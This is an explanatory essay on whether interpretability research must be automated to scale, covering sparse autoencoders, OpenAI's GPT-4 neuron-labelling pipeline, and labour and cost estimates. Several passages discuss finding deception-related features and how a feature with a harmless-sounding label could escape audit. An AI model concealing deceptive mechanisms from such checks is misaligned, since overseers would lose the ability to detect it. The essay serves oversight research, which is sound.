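# Is Automation the Only Way for Interpretability to Scale?

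## Neurons, features, and how an AI model explains them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are one of its main subjects because nobody programs their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, but it doesn't reveal what any of those numbers are for. To find out, researchers often break the network into small units and study what each one responds to. There are far too many units for people to examine them all, so since 2023 several groups have used other language models to do this, a practice called automated interpretability. Many in the field think nothing else can work at the size of current models. Whether they are right depends first on what the units are, how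 researchers explain them, and how they can tell whether an explanation is correct.

### Activations, neurons and circuits

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model represents it as a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is a single computing unit in one of the hidden layers. Bau Lab's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, define it as a unit that takes in numbers from many other units and puts out one number. When that number is high, researchers say the neuron fires. A neuron's value varies with the token and the text, and these values are the raw evidence about its role.

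Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that these features connect into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out part of a computation. At the time, reading everything by hand still looked possible. Distill, the online journal that hosted the project, invited researchers to go through the roughly 10,000 neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1 one by one, which it considered a large number but manageable for a group.

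### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as anyone can tell, it isn't responding to something that cats and cars share. An accurate short description of such a neuron therefore has to list the different things it responds to.

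The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues put forward in 2022. The hypothesis, as described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), is that a network learns more features than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction in activation space rather than with its own neuron. Results from 2026 have reopened the question of how unreadable neurons are.

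A layer with only two neurons shows how this can work. Each activation is a point on a plane. Two features could take one axis each, but three also fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. When only the first feature is present, the activation is $(1, 0)$. Measuring how far that point lies along each of the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero then correctly shows the first feature as on and the others as off.

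With the first two features present together, the same measurement gives ½, ½ and −1, so both show up at half strength. With all three present, they cancel out, leaving no activity in the layer. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and they seldom occur together. The first neuron also takes part in all three features, so somebody who looked at it alone would call it polysemantic, although the features are distinct.

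A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from the language model, turns it into a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{c}$, and then rebuilds the original vector from those strengths. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained, both steps use the same matrix $M$:

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

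Each row of $M$ is one feature direction $\mathbf{f}_i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU is the operation that sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by $\alpha$, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with a few features and leave the rest at zero. The SAE could shrink the second term without using fewer features by making the strengths tiny and the feature vectors very long, so Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every row of $M$.

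They studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Activation vectors there have 512 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. With a dictionary twice as large as the vector, the smaller model yields 1,024 features per layer. Later designs often use separate matrices for the two steps and far larger dictionaries; *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the general form.

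An SAE does not guarantee that its features mean anything. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, uses the term "interpretable feature" only for a feature whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. The reconstruction also loses information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's version, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. When they varied $\alpha$, accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, and no dictionary stood out as the right one. They took this as some evidence, though not proof, that no single correct list of features exists. What counts as explaining "all the features" of a model therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher chooses.

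### Reading a unit by hand

A person interprets a unit in much the same way whether it is a neuron or an SAE feature. They run a large body of text through the model, record the unit's activation on every token, and read the passages where its activation is highest. They guess what those passages have in common, then test the guess, ideally on text they didn't use to form it and by interfering with the unit to see what changes.

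Cunningham and colleagues did this for a feature that seemed to stand for apostrophes. Most of the tokens that activated it were apostrophes, especially at high activations, while the weaker activations included other punctuation. They then removed the feature from the model's activations and measured how the next-token predictions changed. The prediction of "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete possessives and words like "let's". But the feature did not activate on some apostrophes, such as those in "I'll" and "don't", which other features covered. The label "apostrophes" was therefore too broad, and someone who read only the top passages might have missed this.

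The same paper traces a circuit back from a last-layer feature that predicts closing parentheses. The researchers took 20 contexts in which this target feature reached at least half its maximum activation. They switched off each feature in the previous layer in turn, reran the model, and ranked those features by how much the target's activation fell. Repeating this one layer further back gives a tree of causes. A program can build the tree, but people wrote the descriptions of what each feature in it stands for.

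### Explain, simulate, score

In May 2023 a team at OpenAI automated the loop of reading, guessing and testing. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI gave the reason in its announcement: people had traditionally inspected neurons by hand, and that is hard to extend to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The procedure gives GPT-4 two separate jobs. As the explainer it writes a label, and as the simulator it has to predict the neuron's behaviour from the label alone. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps, and OpenAI's published code fills in the details:

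1. Run GPT-2 XL over 50,000 text excerpts, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the 20 excerpts with the highest values.
2. Rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Show the explainer excerpts in which each token stands beside its value, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the simulator the description and a text without the values. It predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token.
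4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

In the third step, the simulator assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10 for each token, and the program averages those numbers, weighted by their probabilities, to get the prediction. If the simulator gives 80% to the value 10 and 20% to the value 5, the prediction is 9.

Write $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ for their averages. The score is then the ordinary correlation coefficient:

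$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict it. In an invented example, the five tokens are "The meeting on Tuesday morning", and the explainer first labels the neuron "days of the week", then "days of the week and times of day".

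| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "days of the week and times of day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meeting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| morning | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The real activations average 3 and the first set of predictions averages 2. The products of the deviations add up to 60 and the squared deviations add up to 62 and 80, so $r = 60/\sqrt{62 \times 80} \approx 0.85$. For the second label, the products add up to 70 and the score is about 0.99.

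The better label correctly gets the higher score. Still, 0.85 is high for a description that completely misses the neuron's second-strongest response. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator that halved all its predictions would get the same score.

Scores also depend on the test text. Neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also report "top-and-random" scores, which mix excerpts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) write in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that this score is based on ten excerpts, five of each kind. Scores on random text alone are clearly lower.

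There is a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard of the paper. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how far the model's predictions for the next token shift. It then compares this shift with the one that results from replacing the neuron's activations with their average value:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average shift with simulated activations}}{\text{average shift with the mean activation}}$$

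A label would score 1 if it captured everything the model uses the neuron for, and 0 if it did no better than the constant average. Because this test takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

### What the first run found

The team ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and published the explanations and scores. OpenAI said that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. It counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, meaning that, by GPT-4's estimate, the explanation accounts for most of what the neuron does on its top-activating text. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. By either count, fewer than one neuron in a hundred scored that high. OpenAI added that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons.

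A label with a high score can still be inaccurate. One label that scored above 0.8 was "days of the week". When Huang and colleagues tested the neuron on new sentences, it fired on "Wednesday" in one, did not fire on "Thursday" in another, and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Bills and colleagues found several ways to raise the scores. Labels improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. More capable explainer models wrote better labels, although OpenAI judged GPT-4's labels to be worse than those people wrote. The largest gain came from explaining directions instead of individual neurons. The team started with random directions in layer 10, then alternated between explaining each direction and adjusting it to fit its explanation better. The resulting directions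 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. One would expect higher scores if meaning lies in directions, but these directions also had an advantage because the team had tuned them to match their labels.

Atkinson and Feucht report that the scores "plummet" as the subject model grows, which is a drawback in a method meant to scale. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain.

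It also named limits that a better explainer alone would not remove. Some neurons may behave in ways too complicated for a short description, or stand for concepts that people have no words for. The labels describe the text a neuron responds to, but not what the neuron does next. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The labels also don't describe the mechanism that makes the neuron fire, so a label could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

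### From neurons to features

The pipeline needs only a unit that produces a number for each token, so researchers could apply it to SAE features with almost no changes. Cunningham and colleagues did so within months, using GPT-4 as the explainer. They used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI's public service no longer provided the probabilities they needed from GPT-4. They list the first five features of one dictionary, which gives a fairer impression than a selection of successes would. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a label about the letter W scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning its predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the feature's real activations. On average, features in the early layers scored well above random directions and the model's own coordinates, but this advantage shrank with depth and had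 almost vanished by the last layer.

Others then applied the approach to much larger models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Anthropic's researchers used a similar method on SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The original prompt has also been used with later models than those it was written for. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, a page on a public website for browsing such units, lists labels that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo wrote with it.

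The rest of the procedure has changed more. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that simulation scoring favours labels that are too broad, and researchers now have ways to score a label that take less compute. By late 2025, the explainer could be a model trained for the task instead of a general-purpose model working from a prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of extra training enabled language models to describe their own features, and that explainers did better the more closely they resembled the model under study.

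## The argument for automation, premise by premise

People usually put the case for automated interpretability in a sentence or two. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, refers to "far too many" combinations of neurons for humans to map, a job that researchers therefore gave to other AIs. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Understanding a model requires an account of its units, whether those are neurons or features.
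2. The units number in the millions.
3. People cannot examine that many.
4. No other route gives the understanding that people want.

If all four hold, anyone who wants to understand a large model needs automation. Whether automation would then succeed depends on a separate premise:

5. The labels that AI systems write are good enough.

Premise (1) doesn't specify how many of the units the account has to cover, but the argument only works if it has to cover all or nearly all of them. If 200 features were enough to tell whether a model is lying, nobody would need to read the other millions, and (2) and (3) would be true but irrelevant. Premise (3) also doesn't specify what should replace the people. It could be a language model that writes labels, an ordinary search program, or a statistical test.

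Premise (4) has to rule out more than any other premise, because it is false if probes or other methods can answer the questions people care about, however many units there are. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect one concept in a model's activations. The researcher chooses the concept in advance and doesn't need a list of units to train the probe.

### Necessity and sufficiency

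Premises (1) to (4) can all be true while (5) is false. Suppose that understanding GPT-2 XL required an account of every neuron, and that automation was the only way to produce one. Automation still wouldn't work yet. Most of GPT-4's labels for those neurons scored poorly. When Huang and colleagues tested the labels with the highest scores, they found high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy", meaning that interfering with a neuron had little of the effect one would expect from its label.

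The reverse can also happen. The image classifier InceptionV1 is small enough for a group of people to read. Perfect AI-written labels would save them a lot of time, but (3) would be false and nobody would strictly need the labels. So evidence that labels are improving supports (5) but doesn't strengthen the case that automation is necessary.

How accurate the labels need to be depends on what they are for. Suppose a model has 30 million features, 100 of which relate to deceiving users, and nine in ten labels are right. If the errors are spread evenly, a search through the labels finds about 90 of the 100. That is plenty for a researcher who wants some examples to study, but a researcher who wants to switch off every such feature would miss about ten and couldn't find them by searching the same labels again.

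### What researchers automate

"Automating interpretability" can refer to several different jobs, which researchers have automated at different times and with different tools.

One job is finding the units, which researchers can do by training a sparse autoencoder or by using earlier methods. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms. They trace automatic neuron-finding back to at least 2019, four years before GPT-4 was first used for labeling, when Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of a trained probe to pick out the neurons that had learned a given concept.

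Writing labels and scoring them are also separate jobs, although the OpenAI pipeline combined them. People can do either job, since Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write and evaluate labels. A scorer doesn't have to be a large model either. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al.) describes a scoring method that uses a model with only 400 million parameters to measure how closely a label matches passages that do and don't activate the feature.

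Tracing circuits has two parts, finding which units affect which others and explaining what the connected units do together. Programs have done the first for several years, while Barez and colleagues cite work from 2026 for the second. Some companies had automated feature labelling further than either part. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had found only a small number of circuits, "through a manual process", although it expected a model to contain millions. He added that Anthropic was working on ways to automate the search.

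Some researchers now want AI agents to run whole investigations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that selects features worth studying in one loop and revises its explanation of each in a second. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the subject "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on a computer and can test causes directly. He reports that models such as Claude and Gemini already do this research when told to, and that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents. His answer is another agent that checks whether a study followed its own plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings generalise.

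Barez and colleagues point out that some agents of this kind work from behaviour alone, without looking at units. They write prompts, read the model's answers and use them to choose the next prompt. One can therefore reject premise (1) and still automate investigations.

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* treats the search for new interpretability methods as an optimisation problem. A candidate method processes the model once, much as one would train an SAE, and then receives a reward for making later tasks faster and more accurate. A method could receive a high reward without producing any labels that a person can read.

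The argument that automation is necessary is mainly about writing and scoring labels. Someone could accept that those tasks need automation and still expect people to trace circuits or plan investigations, or could believe the reverse.

### What "scale" refers to

The first thing people mean by scaling is explaining larger models. OpenAI expected its method to improve "with the pace of AI development", since better models would write better explanations. But the models being explained improve too. Paulo and colleagues note that explaining a feature by the text that activates it means roughly reproducing the computation that leads up to the feature, which gets harder when a capable model is working on a difficult task. They suggest that some features may stay easy to describe by their effect on the output. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has no simple pattern in the text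 that activates it, but switching it on makes the model produce words about reputation.

Amodei says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, labelling all of those features perfectly would cover about 3% of the concepts. More labelling can't cover the rest, because the SAE has to find the missing features first.

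Scale can also mean longer inputs. The passages Paulo and colleagues show their explainer are 32 tokens long, about two dozen words. They expect this to work badly for features that depend on longer stretches of text, and leave those features for future work. Passage length also affects which features activate at all. When they ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features in a large SAE never activated, compared with only 5% for passages of 1,024 tokens.

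Finally, people may want stronger assurance, such as that a model has no mechanism for deception. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature with a harmless-sounding description could still contribute to deception, and the team would have missed it. Labelling more features in the same way wouldn't help, because the team overlooked that feature on the basis of its label.

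Assurance also requires human labour. Barez and colleagues recommend that human experts review a random share of AI-written explanations, and give 5% as an example, which would be 1.5 million explanations for 30 million features. A fixed sample would take much less work, because 1,000 randomly chosen labels are usually enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points, however many features there are. But in the invented model with 100 deception features, a sample of that size has only about a 1 in 300 chance of including even one of them. Sampling can therefore show that labels are generally reliable, but it is a poor way to find a rare and dangerous feature.

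### Some hard cases

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is automation in one sense, because no person chooses the directions. But if that were enough, the conclusion that interpretability needs automation would be trivial, since nobody picks out thousands of feature directions by hand even in a model as small as Pythia-70M. The disagreement is about who or what should explain the unnamed directions that an SAE produces. It makes more sense to say that the SAE automates finding the units and leaves open how to do the rest of the work.

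It is harder to settle whether a probe is an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that an explanation in this field should be model-level (about the network itself), ontic (referring to things that really exist in it), causal-mechanistic (giving the causes that produce the behaviour) and falsifiable. A probe that detects French text is falsifiable because it can easily be tested on new text. But it only shows that the activations contain information about the text's language. The model might not use that information, so a probe alone doesn't meet the causal condition.

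Most automated labels don't meet this standard either, because they leave out the mechanism that makes the unit fire. This is a problem for the necessity argument. A standard strict enough to exclude probes makes (4) easier to defend but (5) harder, because ordinary labels fail it too. If the standard is loose enough to accept labels, it is hard to see why probes shouldn't count. Researchers can add causal tests to either, so those tests don't distinguish labels from probes.

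The best reply is that labels can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, while a probe detects only the concepts its maker chose. This difference makes automation necessary for discovery, but it doesn't show that automation is necessary for understanding.

Some methods fall between the two. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) train probes to predict whether the input has a certain property using only $k$ neurons. When $k = 1$, training finds a single neuron that is highly relevant to the property. The researchers start with a concept, as with any probe, but end with a description of a particular neuron. Software searches all the neurons without a language model writing anything, and no person has to read the neurons it passes over.

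When a person reads 50 features that software has selected, only the selection is automated. Barez and colleagues recommend roughly this division of labour. In their scheme, automated tools extract candidate features, rank them and draft explanations, while people set the scope, review the rankings, audit a sample and decide what the findings imply.

How the software made its choice matters for the argument. It might compare activations in honest and dishonest answers and return the 50 features that differ most. A person can then study a few units out of millions without any AI-written explanations. Or the software might search 30 million AI-written labels for the word "deception". The person then depends on (5) before reading anything, because a deception feature with the wrong label never reaches the list.

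### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI made a fairly weak claim, that manual inspection "doesn't scale well". It didn't call manual inspection impossible or argue that other approaches fail. It presented the work as part of a plan to automate alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and said such techniques were still a long way from being able to reveal behaviours like dishonesty.

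Amodei, too, claims that automation is useful. He writes that Anthropic used AI-written explanations "to scale the process" of identifying what features mean. He also says interpretability is not "an all-or-nothing matter", and that each advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. Someone who believes this can value automation highly without thinking every unit needs a label.

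Paulo and colleagues go further, calling it "infeasible for humans to manually interpret each one" of an SAE's features, which combines premises (2) and (3). They also assume premise (1) in its strong form, writing that each feature "needs a natural language interpretation". These premises make automation necessary for anyone who wants a complete catalogue of features, but understanding a model may not require one.

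The strongest claim predates GPT-4's labels, which OpenAI published in May 2023. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, made it in a series of posts that he began that February with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023). He criticised the field for studying toy problems, where people could easily guess the mechanism. He thought the hard part was coming up with good hypotheses about how a network works. Automating that step, he wrote, "seems to be the only hope" for mechanistic interpretability that scales, and he wanted the AI safety community to devote all its mechanistic work to automating it.

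This is a necessity claim, but it is about hypotheses rather than labels, and it applies only to mechanistic interpretability. Elsewhere in the series, Casper denies that mechanistic methods are uniquely important for AI safety, so he would not accept (4) if the goal is safety in general.

A reader replied that full automation was too high a bar, given how useful human thought is, and suggested that human labour should stay constant as networks grow, or rise only with the logarithm of their size. Under the logarithmic rule, going from a million units to a billion would require 50% more labour, whereas reviewing 5% of the labels would require a thousand times as much. A pipeline that uses AI for every label would therefore still fail to scale by this measure if people had to check a fixed share of the labels.

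In January 2026 the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published Barez's research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. Barez agrees that "interpretability must scale" but says of a model's components that "we cannot enumerate them all". The proposed system therefore relies on automation to answer specific questions rather than to label every unit. For example, a doctor could ask why a medical model advised against surgery. An AI agent would form hypotheses about the cause, such as the patient's age, and look for the components responsible. The doctor would then judge whether the reasoning is sound and could ask for a correction. Nobody has yet built the full system.

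The survey by Barez and colleagues contains both positions. They write that automated interpretability "assumes that manual analysis is the bottleneck", which treats (3) as an assumption. Yet they also call analysis with minimal human involvement "a prerequisite for comprehensive model oversight", a claim of necessity they credit to Foote and colleagues (2023). In a comparison of six approaches to the field, they rate the scalability of automated interpretability as medium and that of the approach based on probes, steering and behavioural tests as high. These ratings are their judgements, not measurements, but they count against the idea that automation is the only approach that scales.

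Others reject mechanistic interpretability itself. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of work have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. If they are right, better labels would not solve the field's problem.

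## How many units there are and how long people would need

Premises (2) and (3), that a model has millions of units and that people cannot examine that many, are mostly matters of counting. The count depends on the unit. GPT-2 XL's architecture fixes its number of neurons at 307,200, whereas researchers choose how many features an SAE has.

### Dictionary sizes

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4 using 40 billion tokens of text. Each SAE covers a single point in its model, which is the middle layer for Claude 3 Sonnet and a layer five-sixths of the way through for GPT-4.

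Many of the 34 million features in the largest Claude dictionary are dead, which both teams define as not activating once in 10 million tokens. About 2% of the smallest Claude dictionary is dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves the largest with roughly 12 million working features. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features therefore probably includes many that nobody could label, since there is no activating text to read. Gao and colleagues changed the training method and had only 7% dead features, so the GPT-4 dictionary has about 15 million working features, more than the largest Claude dictionary despite being half the size.

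The dictionaries in common use in 2026 are much smaller. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical range as 16,384 to 262,144 features. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses dictionaries from both ends of that range for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. These figures are for one layer, but researchers increasingly train an SAE for every layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public set of SAEs for the Qwen models, has 81,920 features at each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, or 5.2 million in total. Even the SAEs for the model with 2 billion parameters have about 790,000 features in total. Neighbouring layers presumably share many features, so these totals count some concepts more than once.

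"Millions" is therefore accurate for a very large dictionary or for all the layers of a mid-sized model, but not for one layer at the usual dictionary size.

### The labour sum

Suppose a trained person needs five minutes to read a unit's top passages, write a label and check it against a few more passages. Working 2,000 hours a year, that person could label 24,000 units. The table's figures are calculated from this assumed rate and from a faster one of one minute per unit.

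| Units to label | Number | Person-years at 5 minutes each | Person-years at 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, one layer, small dictionary | 16,384 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 XL, all neurons | 307,200 | 13 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all layers | 5.2 million | 220 | 44 |
| GPT-4, one layer | 16 million | 670 | 130 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer, largest dictionary | 33.6 million | 1,400 | 280 |

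Leaving out the dead features reduces the last row to about 490 person-years at five minutes each.

As a rough check on the rate, Kim and colleagues timed three interpretability researchers inspecting features of Gemma 2 9B. Their averages ranged from about half a minute to just over a minute per judgement. This was easier than writing labels, because they chose from a few set categories, such as "well explained", and could see AI-written explanations and scores. One of the study's authors later reviewed 233 features more carefully, with suggestions from a language model, which took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. Five minutes seems reasonable for writing an ordinary feature's label from scratch, but a difficult one can take far longer. At an hour per feature, labelling the largest Claude dictionary would take 17,000 person-years.

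Kim and colleagues paid their experts $70 an hour, so a label that takes five minutes would cost $5.83. At that rate, labeling the GPT-4 dictionary by hand would cost about $93 million, and labeling the largest Claude dictionary would cost about $196 million. These are huge sums for a research project, but a large AI company could afford to pay them once.

However, it would have to wait for the results and pay people to redo most of the work for each new model, which needs a new dictionary. Anthropic released this version of Claude 3 Sonnet on 4 March 2024 and published the features on 21 May, 11 weeks later. Labeling the whole dictionary in that time would have taken about 6,500 people working full time, even if the dictionary had been ready on the first day. This estimate covers only labeling, and tracing circuits by hand takes many more hours.

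So (3) is too strong if it means that people can't do the work. Kim and colleagues call manual inspection "infeasible" for anything from 16,384 to 262,144 features, but one person spending five minutes on each could label 16,384 features in about eight months. The 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1, which Distill invited people to read, would take about five months. Cost and delay rule out manual labelling for the largest dictionaries, especially when developers replace their models every few months.

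### What AI labels cost

EleutherAI's paper *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* estimates that its pipeline can explain a million features for $200 using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. At that price, labels for the largest Claude dictionary would cost about $6,700. The estimate may be low, because Llama reads 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. At the token prices implied by the paper's scoring costs, those passages alone would cost about $440 per million features, which is still a tiny fraction of a cent per label.

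Checking the labels costs much more than writing them. Fuzzing, one of the cheaper checks, marks certain tokens in each passage and asks a language model whether the marked tokens match the label. It costs $676 per 100,000 features with Llama as the scorer and about $6,200 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's original simulation method costs $219,100 for the same number of features when Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts the activations one token at a time.

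For the largest Claude dictionary, labelling and fuzzing with Llama would cost about $230,000, less than 1/800 of the cost of human labels. Simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $74 million, more than a third as much as human labels. These estimates use the paper's prices and assume that the cost per feature doesn't change with dictionary size.

The most demanding test, running the model on simulated activations, costs even more. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer model, estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 features and one text of 4,096 tokens. A proper test would need many such texts.

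If people reviewed 5% of explanations, as in the example from Barez and colleagues, 30 million explanations would require about 60 person-years of work at five minutes per review, or 12 at one minute. Automation at this scale removes most of the human labour, but a small research group still could not supply the rest.

### How many units people have judged

People have judged very few units compared with these totals. Bricken and colleagues manually compared features from a dictionary of 4,096 with neurons from the small model's 512, and found the features easier to interpret. They also found that interpretations fitted strong activations better than weak ones. Kim and colleagues cite this study as an example of manual inspection, which they say typically covers around a hundred features.

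The EleutherAI researchers used their pipeline to explain millions of features, but asked people to rate only 81 of the explanations. The raters saw 700 passages in total and scored how well each explanation fitted the passage, from 1 ("not related") to 4 (a full description of the activating tokens).

The largest of these human studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine image models. It covered about 84 randomly chosen units from each model. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

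The participants were crowd workers. To exclude careless ones, the researchers required everyone to pass a set of practice trials and included five extra questions with fairly obvious answers in the 40 real trials. At least 63 people per model passed these checks, so about 30 people judged each unit under a given set of conditions.

With natural images as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images, but neither kind of scale made units easier to interpret. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The 80% figure is also inflated for all of them, because the main test used the new images that activated each unit most and least. When the researchers chose less extreme images, performance fell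 sharply.

In the image models the study examined, units did not become clearer as the models improved, so the time people need per unit would stay about the same while the number of units grew. However, the study measures whether people can recognise what activates a unit, which is easier than describing it, and its units are not SAE features.

People can also save labour by judging a small sample and training a classifier to extend their judgements. Kim and colleagues tried this on all 16,384 features of their dictionary. The three experts placed 233 different features in final categories by hand, and classifiers assigned the rest. The researchers compared both kinds of judgement with their own careful review of the 233 features, using a score that gives each category equal weight and reaches 1 when every judgement agrees. The experts scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifiers between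 0.23 and 0.29. This was a hard test for the classifiers, because the system was designed to send ambiguous features to the experts. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that a few hundred human judgements can replace many thousands.

### Whose number is it?

These calculations all treat the size of a dictionary as if it were a fact about the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the dictionary size a researcher chooses from the unknown number of features in the model. Because the researcher chooses the size, critics can object that "34 million features" describes an experiment more than it describes Claude 3 Sonnet.

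Bricken and colleagues show how much the choice of dictionary size matters. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. As the dictionary grows, one feature is often replaced by several narrower ones, which they call feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three. One responds more to the letters and another to the digits. The third responds to base64 that contains ordinary text, which the researchers discovered only after decoding some of the strings. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

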